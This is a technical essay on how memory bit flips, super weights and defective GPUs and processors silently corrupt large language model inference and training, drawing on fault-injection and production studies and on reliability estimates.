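In the tests by Sun and colleagues, performance fell by 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and by 3.2% on tasks that required the model to write text. A multiple-choice answer stays correct if the correct option keeps the highest score, but a single changed symbol can make a written solution wrong. In one run, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a maths problem, and the final answer was wrong.

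Writing out the steps still helped on the same set of problems, because the model sometimes recovered from a bad token. When Sun and colleagues corrupted activations only during the reasoning, the final answers hardly changed. Chai and colleagues found that maths problems were among the more robust tasks, but they used only one test example from each dataset, so their ranking of tasks is less reliable.

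The errors are often hard to recognise. Wen and colleagues flipped random weight bits at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$ and sorted the wrong answers by type. At the lowest rates, most of the wrong answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, some answers to maths problems mixed English with Chinese or stopped early, and at high rates the models produced nonsense. The faulty server configuration that affected Claude also caused mixed languages, so a user can't identify the cause from the text alone.

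Studies disagree about which parts of a model are most fragile. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which computes the logits, was the weakest component, whereas Wen and colleagues found the attention and MLP layers more sensitive. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Chai and colleagues calculated how often an error in a component's output led to a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues flipped a fixed share of each component's bits, so larger components received more flips, and the MLPs hold over 60% of the weights in the models they examined.

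Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the last three or four layers did more harm than earlier ones, because the model had fewer steps left to mask them. They also flipped bits in the key-value cache, where the GPU keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. This reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point overall, but the effect varied sharply between layers. In the Phi model, accuracy was 82.50% after flips in one layer's cache and 73.33% after flips in the next.

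Mixture-of-experts models can leave a damaged expert unused. Huang and colleagues found that such a model withstood damaged weights better than an ordinary one, even on multiple-choice tasks. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on those tasks, but they used different models and flipped two bits at a time, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Both groups found the router sensitive to damage. When Sun and colleagues damaged only router weights, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and the generated text changed in 47.4% of those trials.

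### A few weights that matter far more than the rest

Some weights affect a model's behaviour far more than others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight could destroy a model's ability to write text. They call these "super weights" and can find them by running the model once and looking for unusually large activations.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set known super weights to zero in five models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 texts tested, which suggests that these positions are fixed in the trained network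 regardless of the prompt.

Size alone doesn't identify these weights. Subramanian and colleagues set the largest weights in five other models to zero and saw no measurable effect. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) instead scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores from a 3-billion-weight Llama model, or one in two million, reduced its performance to near zero on most of the paper's tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did much less damage.

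Some failures were subtle. When a damaged Qwen model was asked to split $20 equally between a boy and his three siblings, it divided the money by three instead of four.

Whole experts can be just as important. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen model made its output repetitive and uninformative. A random flip is unlikely to hit one of those three, but some flips could still do harm even in a model with many unused experts.

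A trained network can depend on a super weight that the task itself does not require. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to repair the damage. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a different mechanism, distributed over many weights.

### Can a functional account predict which flips do harm?

The experiments on removing weights are a good guide to the effects of flips that shrink a weight. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a typical weight has almost the same effect as setting the weight to zero, so this flip should be harmless in most weights and disastrous in a super weight.

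The score that Datta and colleagues use comes from an approximation. If each weight $\theta_i$ changes to $\theta_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \sum_i \epsilon_i\, \theta_i\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This formula is accurate only for small $\epsilon_i$. When the weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest fraction bit gives $\epsilon = 1/128$, so the formula should work well. Flipping the sign gives −2, where the formula is doubtful, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, where it is useless. For that last flip, the number format is a better guide to the effect than the weight's original importance, which hardly matters because almost any weight with a nonzero input can overwhelm the layer.

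An engineer can combine both kinds of knowledge in a simple estimate. If flips are rare enough that two seldom interact, the expected number of harmful flips in a given period is

$$\sum_i p_i\, h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that bit $i$ flips without being repaired, and $h_i$ is the probability that the flip does harm. The first depends on the memory, its error correction and its surroundings. Researchers can estimate the second from the specified program by injecting faults.

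In a bfloat16 model, random flips are much more likely to do harm by hitting a weight's highest exponent bit than by hitting a super weight. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion of these exponent bits, while a dozen super weights contain only 192 bits in total. An 8-bit integer format removes the flips that make a weight enormous, so a few sensitive positions can account for much more of the remaining risk.

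The OPT-125M experiment is consistent with this. If every collapse came from a single critical bit, 26 collapses in 500 trials would imply about 180 critical bits among roughly 680 million. Protecting those bits would take very little extra memory, but someone would first have to find them by studying the network.

Positions found this way can remain useful when developers build on a model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that bits that were harmful to flip in language models were still harmful to flip after developers reused the models in systems that also process images. Flipping those bits reduced accuracy by at least half.

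These predictions use the weights, activations and gradients, and don't require a human-readable account of what the network has learned. Such an account might explain why a particular weight is critical or what kind of mistake losing it would cause. But knowing that a model recalls capitals by adding up attributes isn't enough to identify which of its 128 billion bits, if flipped, would make it name Lyon as the capital of France.

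## Defective chips that give wrong answers silently

If a particle strike damages one stored number, reloading the weights repairs it, but reloading can't repair a defective arithmetic circuit. The circuit can miscalculate whenever the network gives it numbers that trigger the flaw, and give correct results the rest of the time.

### How a circuit can fail for some numbers only

Suppose a chip adds four-bit numbers column by column, and the wire that should pass a carry from the second column (counting from the right) to the third always reads 0. The chip still adds 5 and 1 correctly, because 0101 + 0001 = 0110 needs a carry only out of the first column. But adding 3 and 1 also needs a carry out of the second column, so the chip returns 0000 (0) instead of 0100 (4).

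Six of the 16 possible combinations of the numbers' two lowest bits need the missing carry, so with random inputs 37.5% of the sums are wrong, each by exactly four. A program that adds only multiples of four would never get a wrong answer, and a test that used only such numbers would miss the defect.

Nothing reports an error, because 0 is a valid number. To detect the mistake, the chip would need the correct answer from another source.

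Engineers call this kind of defect a permanent fault, although its effects may come and go. For example, a circuit that is slightly too slow may fail only when the chip is hot or the voltage dips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists three origins of permanent faults: manufacturing defects that escape testing, hidden defects that become active early in a chip's working life, and wear.

Permanent faults also produce different errors from random memory flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They held one signal at a time at 0 or 1 while the simulated chip ran 63 small programs. About half of the corrupted outputs were zeros, mainly because faults in control circuits prevented a calculation and left the output memory in its initial state. Nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.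 Only 1% were infinities or NaNs, which software can most easily recognise as errors.

When a fault flipped bits, it usually flipped several at once, and it affected the exponent bits least. Most fault-injection experiments on language models flip one or two bits at random positions, so they don't reproduce this pattern. The share of zeros in the simulation may not carry over to real software, because the simulation's output memory started out full of zeros, and a program that reuses memory could be left with old numbers instead.

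### Processors that miscalculate

Most software assumes that a processor either computes correctly or stops. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that some cores (the separate computing units within a processor) in Google's processors had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally returned wrong results without stopping. They called these cores "mercurial". A defect can affect only one component of a core, so a small change to a program can make the core much more or less reliable.

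Meta described similar errors in the same year. In one case, a machine occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, and a database lost files as a result (retold in Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*).

Google and Meta gave only rough figures for how common such processors were. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. Tests before the processors entered service caught 90% of the faulty ones.

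They then studied 27 faulty processors closely. For a given processor and test, the wrong bits tended to appear at the same positions each time, a pattern that random strikes would not produce. Yet using a defective instruction didn't guarantee an error. On one processor, seven tests used the same defective instruction, and only two failed.

Heat explained some of the puzzling failures. One processor failed a certain test only above 59°C, which is within its normal working range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Another processor failed a test only if a different test had run first. The earlier test had heated the chip to a temperature that the later test could hardly produce alone.

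### The defective GPUs at ByteDance

The most detailed evidence about GPUs in real use comes from Zheng and colleagues, who examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed numerical checks when engineers ran real training workloads on them offline, and the other 13 had disrupted live training jobs. The researchers repeated workloads and individual kernels on the defective GPUs and compared the results with those from healthy ones.

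Some defects caused crashes that looked like programming errors. In one job, the software divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder, which should always be smaller than that size. A defective GPU returned a remainder that was too large. A few lines later, the program crashed when it used this remainder to look up an entry beyond the end of a table. The error message pointed to the lookup, where the code was correct.

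Only 25% of the defects were detected before deployment. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to ageing. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that intensive computation puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance.

A defect discovered late may not have developed late, because a rare error can go unnoticed for months. A GPU's error rate typically rose once errors had begun, which is better evidence of ageing. Alibaba found 90% of the faulty processors in tests before service, and the contrast may partly reflect how the two companies tested and how long they watched each device.

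The first detected error occurred in a matrix multiplication on four of the 23 GPUs, in a mixture-of-experts kernel on another four, and in an attention kernel on three. On the other 12, it occurred in six other kinds of kernel, including normalisation and averaging, with two GPUs for each kind. The researchers repeated the matrix multiplication in different number formats on the four GPUs that had failed at it. Each GPU's general-purpose cores handled float32 and float64. Its tensor cores, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, handled the other formats, including TF32, a version of float32 with a shorter fraction.

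| GPU | float32 | float64 | bfloat16 | float16 | TF32 | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. Four devices are too few to show that bfloat16 is safe, and a second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a counterexample. It traced errors on one GPU to a single execution unit whose matrix circuits gave wrong results for bfloat16 inputs, while the general-purpose circuits in the same unit handled the same inputs correctly.

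The errors depended on the values being multiplied as well as their format. Zheng and colleagues repeated matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs while varying the range of the inputs. In float32, two of them made errors in every range tested, but the third made errors only in some. In float64, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time. The errors also differed in size, staying below 0.001 on one GPU, small enough for later steps to mask, and reaching the order of 10,000 on another.

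Lei and colleagues saw the same dependence on another GPU, where a matrix multiplication went wrong only in certain numerical ranges. They repeated one failing calculation about 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the only wrong values were a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity. When they trained a small language model 50 times on this GPU with identical settings, only one run diverged from the rest.

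Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defect caused errors by replaying the workload that had first raised suspicion. The replay was deterministic, so healthy hardware had to reproduce every bit and any difference counted as an error. Failure rates ranged from 100% of replays on the worst GPUs to 1 in 100 million for the rarest failures.

The GPUs' own monitoring showed no sign of these faults. Clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and the status registers and performance counters matched those of healthy devices. The number of memory errors the hardware reported was unrelated to the wrong results.

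### Defects that keep coming back

Lei and colleagues monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one detected incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss. The true rate may be higher, because the monitoring covered only some of the calculations.

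The researchers reproduced every incident on the GPU where it had occurred, although the next error took anywhere from seconds to days to appear. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Removing those GPUs would not have lowered the rate of errors caused by cosmic rays. But with only 18 incidents, a split that uneven could happen by chance about one time in ten, so the repeated errors on the same GPUs are stronger evidence that the chips were defective.

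In one of these cases, a GPU stored a float32 number correctly but later read it back with one bit changed, and its error-correcting memory did not report an error. The error looked exactly like the effect of a particle strike, but the fault was in the device, which makes defective chips harder to distinguish from memory flips. In another case, a GPU with a known memory fault passed every diagnostic test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

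### Why stress tests missed most of the defects

The usual way to look for a bad GPU is to run a demanding test program, such as a long loop of matrix multiplications, and check the results. Zheng and colleagues found that the chip maker's diagnostic tools identified 30% of the confirmed defective GPUs and a popular stress test called GPU-Burn identified 20%. A third tool, which searches for inputs especially likely to expose errors, identified 37.5%.

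A stress test misses a defect if the test never creates the conditions that trigger it. Matrix multiplications won't expose a fault that appears only in a normalisation kernel, and random inputs may never fall in the range of values that triggers a fault. Training a language model runs many different kernels in a particular sequence, on numbers that depend on the weights and the training text.

A defect that rarely appears is also hard to reproduce, even with exactly the right workload. If it appears in a share $p$ of replays, an engineer needs about $3/p$ replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 replays if the share is 1%, and 300 million if it is 1 in 100 million, which would take more than nine years at one replay per second.

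The miss rate also depends on which GPUs are in the sample. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostics identified only two of eight faulty machines, compared with about 70% in an earlier ByteDance report. Lei and colleagues explain that all eight had passed strict stress tests before they entered the training cluster, so only defects that were hard to detect remained. Most of the defects that Zheng and colleagues recorded were also discovered after deployment, so their sample probably has the same bias. The tests may catch a larger share of all defective GPUs, but that doesn't help a company whose remaining defective GPUs have already passed them.

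### Ten runs from one checkpoint

The hardest cases for engineers were jobs that kept running but behaved strangely. In one training job at ByteDance, the loss suddenly rose sharply. Loss spikes are familiar in training large models, and engineers usually suspect the data, the code or an unstable learning procedure before they suspect a chip.

The engineers restarted the job from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Zheng and colleagues describe what happened over ten runs on the same cluster:

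- Runs 1 and 2 had similar loss spikes.
- Runs 3 and 4 went normally, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware.
- Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 had spikes again, at completely different steps from the earlier ones.

After two runs, the evidence favoured a software or data problem, because a bad batch of text or a bug in the code would typically cause trouble at the same point each time. But other runs were normal, or had spikes at different points, which counted against that explanation. The gradients also contained very large, apparently random values, which suggested a fault in the floating-point circuits. The engineers stopped the training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

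The moving spikes alone couldn't have shown that a chip was defective, because the effects of a race condition can also come and go between runs. So can those of an unstable training procedure, if rounding differences destabilize some runs and not others. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network connections between GPUs altered the loss, because it changed the order of additions. In another experiment, moving a healthy job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

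To tell hardware faults from software bugs, engineers therefore have to remove these other sources of variation and compare devices directly. If two GPUs receive the same inputs and run the same instructions in the same order, a software bug should produce the same wrong answer on both, but a defective circuit will eventually make their answers differ. Zheng and colleagues report that without such a comparison, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug in correct code.

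### What it takes to predict the error

When memory bits flip at random, an engineer can measure the hardware's flip rate separately from the network's sensitivity to flips. This separation doesn't work for a defective arithmetic circuit, because the numbers the network sends it affect whether it fails.

Suppose a run performs a series of operations on a defective circuit. Operation $k$ has inputs $x_k$, and the chip is in state $s_k$ at that moment, which includes its temperature and voltage. The expected number of wrong results is

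$$\sum_k q(x_k, s_k)$$

where $q$ is the chance that this particular circuit gets the operation wrong. The specified program determines the inputs, at least until the first error changes the later ones. The function $q$ belongs to the chip, and someone has to measure it there. A complete list of the weights contains no information about $q$. A perfect map of the defect, on the other hand, can't show which numbers the network will produce when a user asks about France.

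Suppose a GPU multiplies incorrectly whenever a certain input is between 4 and 6. The prompt about the capital of France makes that input 4.7, and the same question about Japan makes it 1.2. If the error is large enough, the model on this GPU will answer "Lyon" to the first prompt every time and still answer "Tokyo" to the second. Someone who tested only this machine would see a consistent mistake about one topic, as if the network had learned a wrong fact.

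Knowing a network's output for every prompt on healthy hardware would not be enough to predict its behaviour on a defective chip, because two networks whose outputs match on every healthy chip can differ on a defective one. Some neurons replace negative sums with zero. If a developer doubles such a neuron's bias (a constant added to the sum) and all its incoming weights, and halves all its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same. This holds even in floating-point arithmetic, unless a number becomes too large or small for the format, because doubling or halving a number changes only its exponent. But the neuron's activation doubles, so a harmless 2.4 becomes 4.8 and enters the faulty band.

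How much physical detail a prediction needs depends on the defect. For the broken carry wire, an engineer could add one rule to the specified program ("always drop this carry") and compute every wrong sum exactly, without considering voltages. Predicting errors that appear only when the chip is hot also requires knowing its temperature, which can depend on unrelated programs that ran earlier. Zheng and colleagues could not identify which interaction inside the chip caused the errors in some of their GPUs. An engineer can still measure how often such a GPU fails on a given workload, but has to repeat the measurement as the chip deteriorates.

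## What silent errors do to training

A chip that miscalculates while serving a finished model can corrupt its answers but doesn't change the stored weights. During training, the software uses the chip's results to update the weights, so one miscalculation can alter the model that everyone later uses. Silent errors occur regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

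### From one wrong product to the weights

Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, which it multiplies by an input of 2. The target output is 0.9, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. Eight GPUs each hold a copy of the weight and process the same example. Seven correctly compute an output of 1, but the eighth has a faulty multiplier and returns 5.

1. The wrong product becomes an activation of 5 on the faulty GPU.
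2. The loss on that GPU is 8.405 instead of 0.005.
3. The gradient is the difference from the target times the input, so the faulty GPU computes 8.2 and the others 0.2.
4. The GPUs average their gradients and get 1.2 instead of 0.2.
5. The optimiser, the part of the software that changes the weights, uses this average on every GPU. All eight copies receive the same wrong update, so comparing them afterwards reveals nothing.
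6. The next step starts from the wrong weight.

The optimiser also keeps records that carry the error forward. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close variant, which stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square. With the settings that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) use in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and leaving out some minor terms, the rule is

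$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient has been 0.2 for a long time, $m$ is 0.2, $v$ is 0.04, and the weight moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step. The faulty average of 1.2 raises $m$ to 0.30 and $v$ to 0.0414, so the weight moves by 1.47$\eta$. Suppose the hardware then works correctly and the gradient returns to 0.2. The weight still moves by 1.43$\eta$ at the next step and 1.15$\eta$ ten steps after the error. After 50 steps, $m$ is almost back to normal but $v$ is still too high, so the weight moves slightly too little, and this takes a few thousand steps to wear off.

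If a much larger error made the averaged gradient a million, the weight would still move by only about 3.2$\eta$, because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ grow together. But $v$ would then be so large that the weight would barely move for the next 20,000 steps. Training software usually prevents this by clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient drove $v$ to infinity and training stalled.

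Gradient clipping can discard the work of every GPU for a step. It multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so if the norm overflows to infinity, the gradient is multiplied by zero. The optimiser then updates the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients.

### Why the loss can recover when the weights don't

After a finished model answers a prompt, the software discards the activations, along with any error in them, and the next answer starts from the same weights. During training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in those weights carries over. A checkpoint saves the weights and the optimiser's averages, so restarting from one made after the error restores the error too.

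Training can correct for silent errors because each update depends on the current weights, including any wrong ones, and moves them towards a lower loss. But many combinations of weights can give the same loss, so the weights need not return to the values they had before the error.

Suppose a network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both inputs are 1 in every training example, and the target is 1. Training has brought both weights to 0.5 when an error raises the first to 0.9. The output is now 1.4, and ordinary gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.7 and 0.3. The output is 1 again and the loss is back to zero. But if a user later enters 1 and 0, the network returns 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would have returned without the error.

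An error in training can therefore have no lasting effect, cause a visible collapse, or leave a normal loss with different weights.

### Errors with little or no lasting effect

The best evidence from real defects comes from Ma and colleagues, who obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both. The software was deterministic, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the defective hardware.

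They first tested single operations. After each attention or MLP block, they compared the two machines' results and overwrote the wrong ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst, nearly 3% of the values from attention in the forward pass were wrong. On ten of the 12, fewer than 2 in 100,000 were wrong, and the errors often came in bursts with long correct stretches between them. Some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

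These errors mattered much less for a whole optimiser step. In a second test, Ma and colleagues let errors build up during a step and reset the weights afterwards. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. On 12 of the 15 machines, it never exceeded 2%.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well training masks widespread small errors by changing 10% of the values in a model's tensors (its arrays of numbers) by 1% or 10% during training. The loss initially differed from that of an undisturbed run by less than 0.1, or less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Arithmetic explains part of this. A sum of 1,000 terms of size 1 with random signs typically has a total of about 32. Changing 100 of those terms by 10% typically shifts the total by about 1, or 3%.

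The test is less informative about defects that make a few values wrong by enormous factors, since one such value can dominate a sum. On GPUs with real defects, Zheng and colleagues found that wrong tensor values appeared well before any difference in the loss, so a normal loss curve can't show when the errors began.

The damage also depends on how often errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained a model with 60 million weights. In one of the most sensitive operations, they flipped an exponent bit at different rates and measured the loss after 1,000 steps. The loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in about one step in 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with a fault in one step in 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. When faults are rare, later correct steps can repair most of the damage.

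The repair still takes training time. In a longer test, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, targeting operations and bits where faults did a lot of harm. Their three models, with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, finished with losses that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. On average, each fault therefore set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Real faults are much rarer, and most would hit less sensitive places.

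### When training visibly fails

*LLM-PRISM* covers the largest number of complete training runs. It first simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, adding errors with these patterns to one GPU's results. Some simulated defects acted at every step, and others in as few as one step in 1,000.

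They counted a run as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1% of the healthy value of 28.54, because healthy runs varied by up to that much. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights.

| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

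Silent errors seriously damaged only a minority of runs. When a defect acted at every step in float16, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the worst 5% of finished runs had a perplexity of at least 192.4. Defects that acted in 1% of steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity in any format.

*LLM-PRISM* attributes the higher crash rates of bfloat16 and the 8-bit format to their narrower range. This can't be right for bfloat16, which has a far wider range than float16. A more likely reason is that flipping an exponent bit can cause a far larger error in bfloat16 than in float16, and the result can then overflow in later operations.

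The studies disagree about where in a training step errors do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass usually did little harm, but errors in the backward pass could raise the gradient's norm from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$, or to infinity. In *LLM-PRISM*, the most harmful errors included those in the forward pass and those in the gradients that one layer passes back to the previous one. Errors in the weight gradients had little effect.

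Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* averaged the weight gradients over many GPUs, which diluted the errors from any one of them, while Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. The errors also differed. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in a small part of the chip, while some of the simulated defects corrupted a whole row of a matrix at once, which passed more errors to the later layers.

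The same defect can also be harmless in one training run and ruin another. With cautious settings, a language model trained on each of 12 defective machines ended with a loss at most 0.2% above the healthy result. With a learning rate ten times higher, the results were clearly worse on several machines and training diverged on one, although training went well on a healthy machine at that rate. One defective machine made no errors on the standard model but produced NaNs on a model with wider layers, perhaps because the larger model used more of the chip. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not save that run.

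Sometimes the outcome depends on when the error occurs. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the loss spiked partway through training on some defective machines and then recovered, and the finished models performed normally. On another machine, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy machine. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. The same machine produced normal models on two other sets of questions.

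### A normal loss with different weights

Ma and colleagues also trained a model with the size and design of Llama 3 8B from scratch for 2,500 steps on both machines in each pair, this time without correcting any errors. The loss curves from the defective and healthy machines were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One defective machine matched its healthy counterpart exactly for the first 450 steps, then made its first error, and its weights began to drift too.

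The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, even though some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues infer that hardware errors mainly start the drift, and that training then amplifies it.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested such amplification without faulty hardware in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained two copies of a small image classifier with all randomness fixed, so the copies would have stayed identical if the researchers hadn't slightly changed one. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the final weights substantially different. Networks with weights partway between the two had a much higher loss, which suggests that training had found two separate solutions. Reordering the neurons to match the networks more closely didn't remove this increase in loss, so the networks probably differed in more than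 the order of their neurons.

The sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes still led to a separate solution. *LLM-PRISM* reports a similar pattern. Defects that began at step 2,571 led to a wider range of final perplexities than those that began at step 5,142 or 7,713, but the earlier defects also had longer to do damage. Kwok and colleagues found exceptions in fine-tuned language models, some of which became more sensitive after longer initial training.

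An error's immediate effect on the loss is a poor predictor of its lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of two small language models during training. In attention, the network compares each token's "query" with other tokens' "keys" to determine how much of each token's "value" to use. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded, while errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end.

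The small initial effect makes sense, because the shares of attention always add up to 100%, however wrong a query is. Xia and colleagues suggest that the misplaced attention then distorts the weight updates. But errors in values distort those updates too, so this doesn't fully explain why only errors in queries and keys last.

Three of these studies measured whether models with different weights also behave differently. Ma and colleagues found that, on a healthy machine, reordering the training examples changed 6.7% of their fine-tuned models' answers on CosmosQA, 18.7% on a set of science questions and 56.8% on a set of maths problems, where the model was right only about 37% of the time. Apart from the one collapse, training on defective machines changed no more answers than reordering did, and accuracy stayed about the same.

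Xia and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and corrupted ten numbers at a time, about once per step, for roughly 800 steps. The final loss rose by only about 0.02, but the most likely next token differed from the uncorrupted model's at 5.8% of positions for Llama and 6.9% for Qwen. Both models were early in training, when near-ties between tokens are probably common, so a fully trained model's predictions might change less.

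In the third and more worrying comparison, *LLM-PRISM* tested versions of the larger GPT-2 model on two reading tasks, filling in missing words in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. Even some models with near-normal perplexity were less accurate than healthy ones. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can barely change when a model loses a skill that affects only a few of them. But two healthy models with the same perplexity can also differ on a particular task, so it takes many healthy runs to tell how much of a drop the faults caused.

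None of these three studies tested less routine behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses or how it handles rare inputs. The two-weight example suggests that differences there could go unnoticed. The studies didn't check whether a defect changes the algorithm a network learns. They also didn't show whether one defect, repeated over months, would push different models towards the same change in behaviour. The models whose behaviour they compared had at most about 7 billion weights, and no study followed a large model through its full training on thousands of chips.

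### Explaining a model and explaining its origin

Suppose a defective GPU corrupts a gradient during training, and the finished model outputs "Lyon" as the capital of France. The effects of the error are now part of the weights. Someone who evaluates the exact function those weights define will find that "Lyon" has the highest logit and, if its lead over the next token is large enough, can predict that the model will output it on every healthy chip. Once the weights are known, knowing about the corrupted gradient doesn't improve the prediction. If researchers find the circuit that produces "Lyon", they can also explain the behaviour without mentioning hardware.

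During training, predicting what the model will become requires the optimiser's averages and the remaining training data as well as the weights. These are all numbers, so a functional description can include them without specifying which chip produced them.

Explaining why the model has these weights is a different task. For a fully deterministic run without hardware errors, the starting weights, the data and their order, and the specified program are enough, because repeating the run gives the same bits. A hardware error can make the same inputs and program produce different weights, so a complete causal explanation has to include the error. The error can't be spotted from the final weights alone, because a weight of 0.7 looks as ordinary as a weight of 0.5. To find it, engineers need earlier checkpoints and a deterministic replay on working hardware.

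Suppose they do this, and the replayed model answers "Paris". The error in March then changed the answer, but the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that many other small changes, such as a different order of examples, might have done the same. To find out whether the defect made "Lyon" more likely, the engineers would have to train many models with it and many without it. If 3 of 100 models in each group answer "Lyon", the error only selected one of the outcomes that training could have produced anyway. If 40 of the affected models do, the defect itself explains the mistake.

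Most of the fine-tuned models that Ma and colleagues tested resemble the case with 3 in 100, because training on defective machines changed no more answers than changing the data order did. But one model fine-tuned on a defective machine scored 0% on CosmosQA, while models fine-tuned on healthy machines scored about 90% with either data order. An explanation of that failure has to include the defective hardware.

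## Measuring, detecting and correcting hardware faults

A defective GPU can ruin a model, but chips nearly always compute what their programs specify. To decide whether a prediction has to allow for hardware faults, reliability engineers estimate how many failures to expect and compare this with how many they can accept. They also build in checks and repairs to reduce failures.

### How many failures to expect

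The basic estimate multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{expected failures} = \text{devices} \times \text{hours} \times \text{fault rate} \times P(\text{not masked})$$

The fault rate is the average number of faults per device per hour. It is usually tiny, so engineers quote it per billion hours, in FIT ("failures in time"). The last term is the probability that an error escapes masking. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) points out that the rate of silent corruption depends on the application as well as the chip, so this term can change when the same chip runs a different program.

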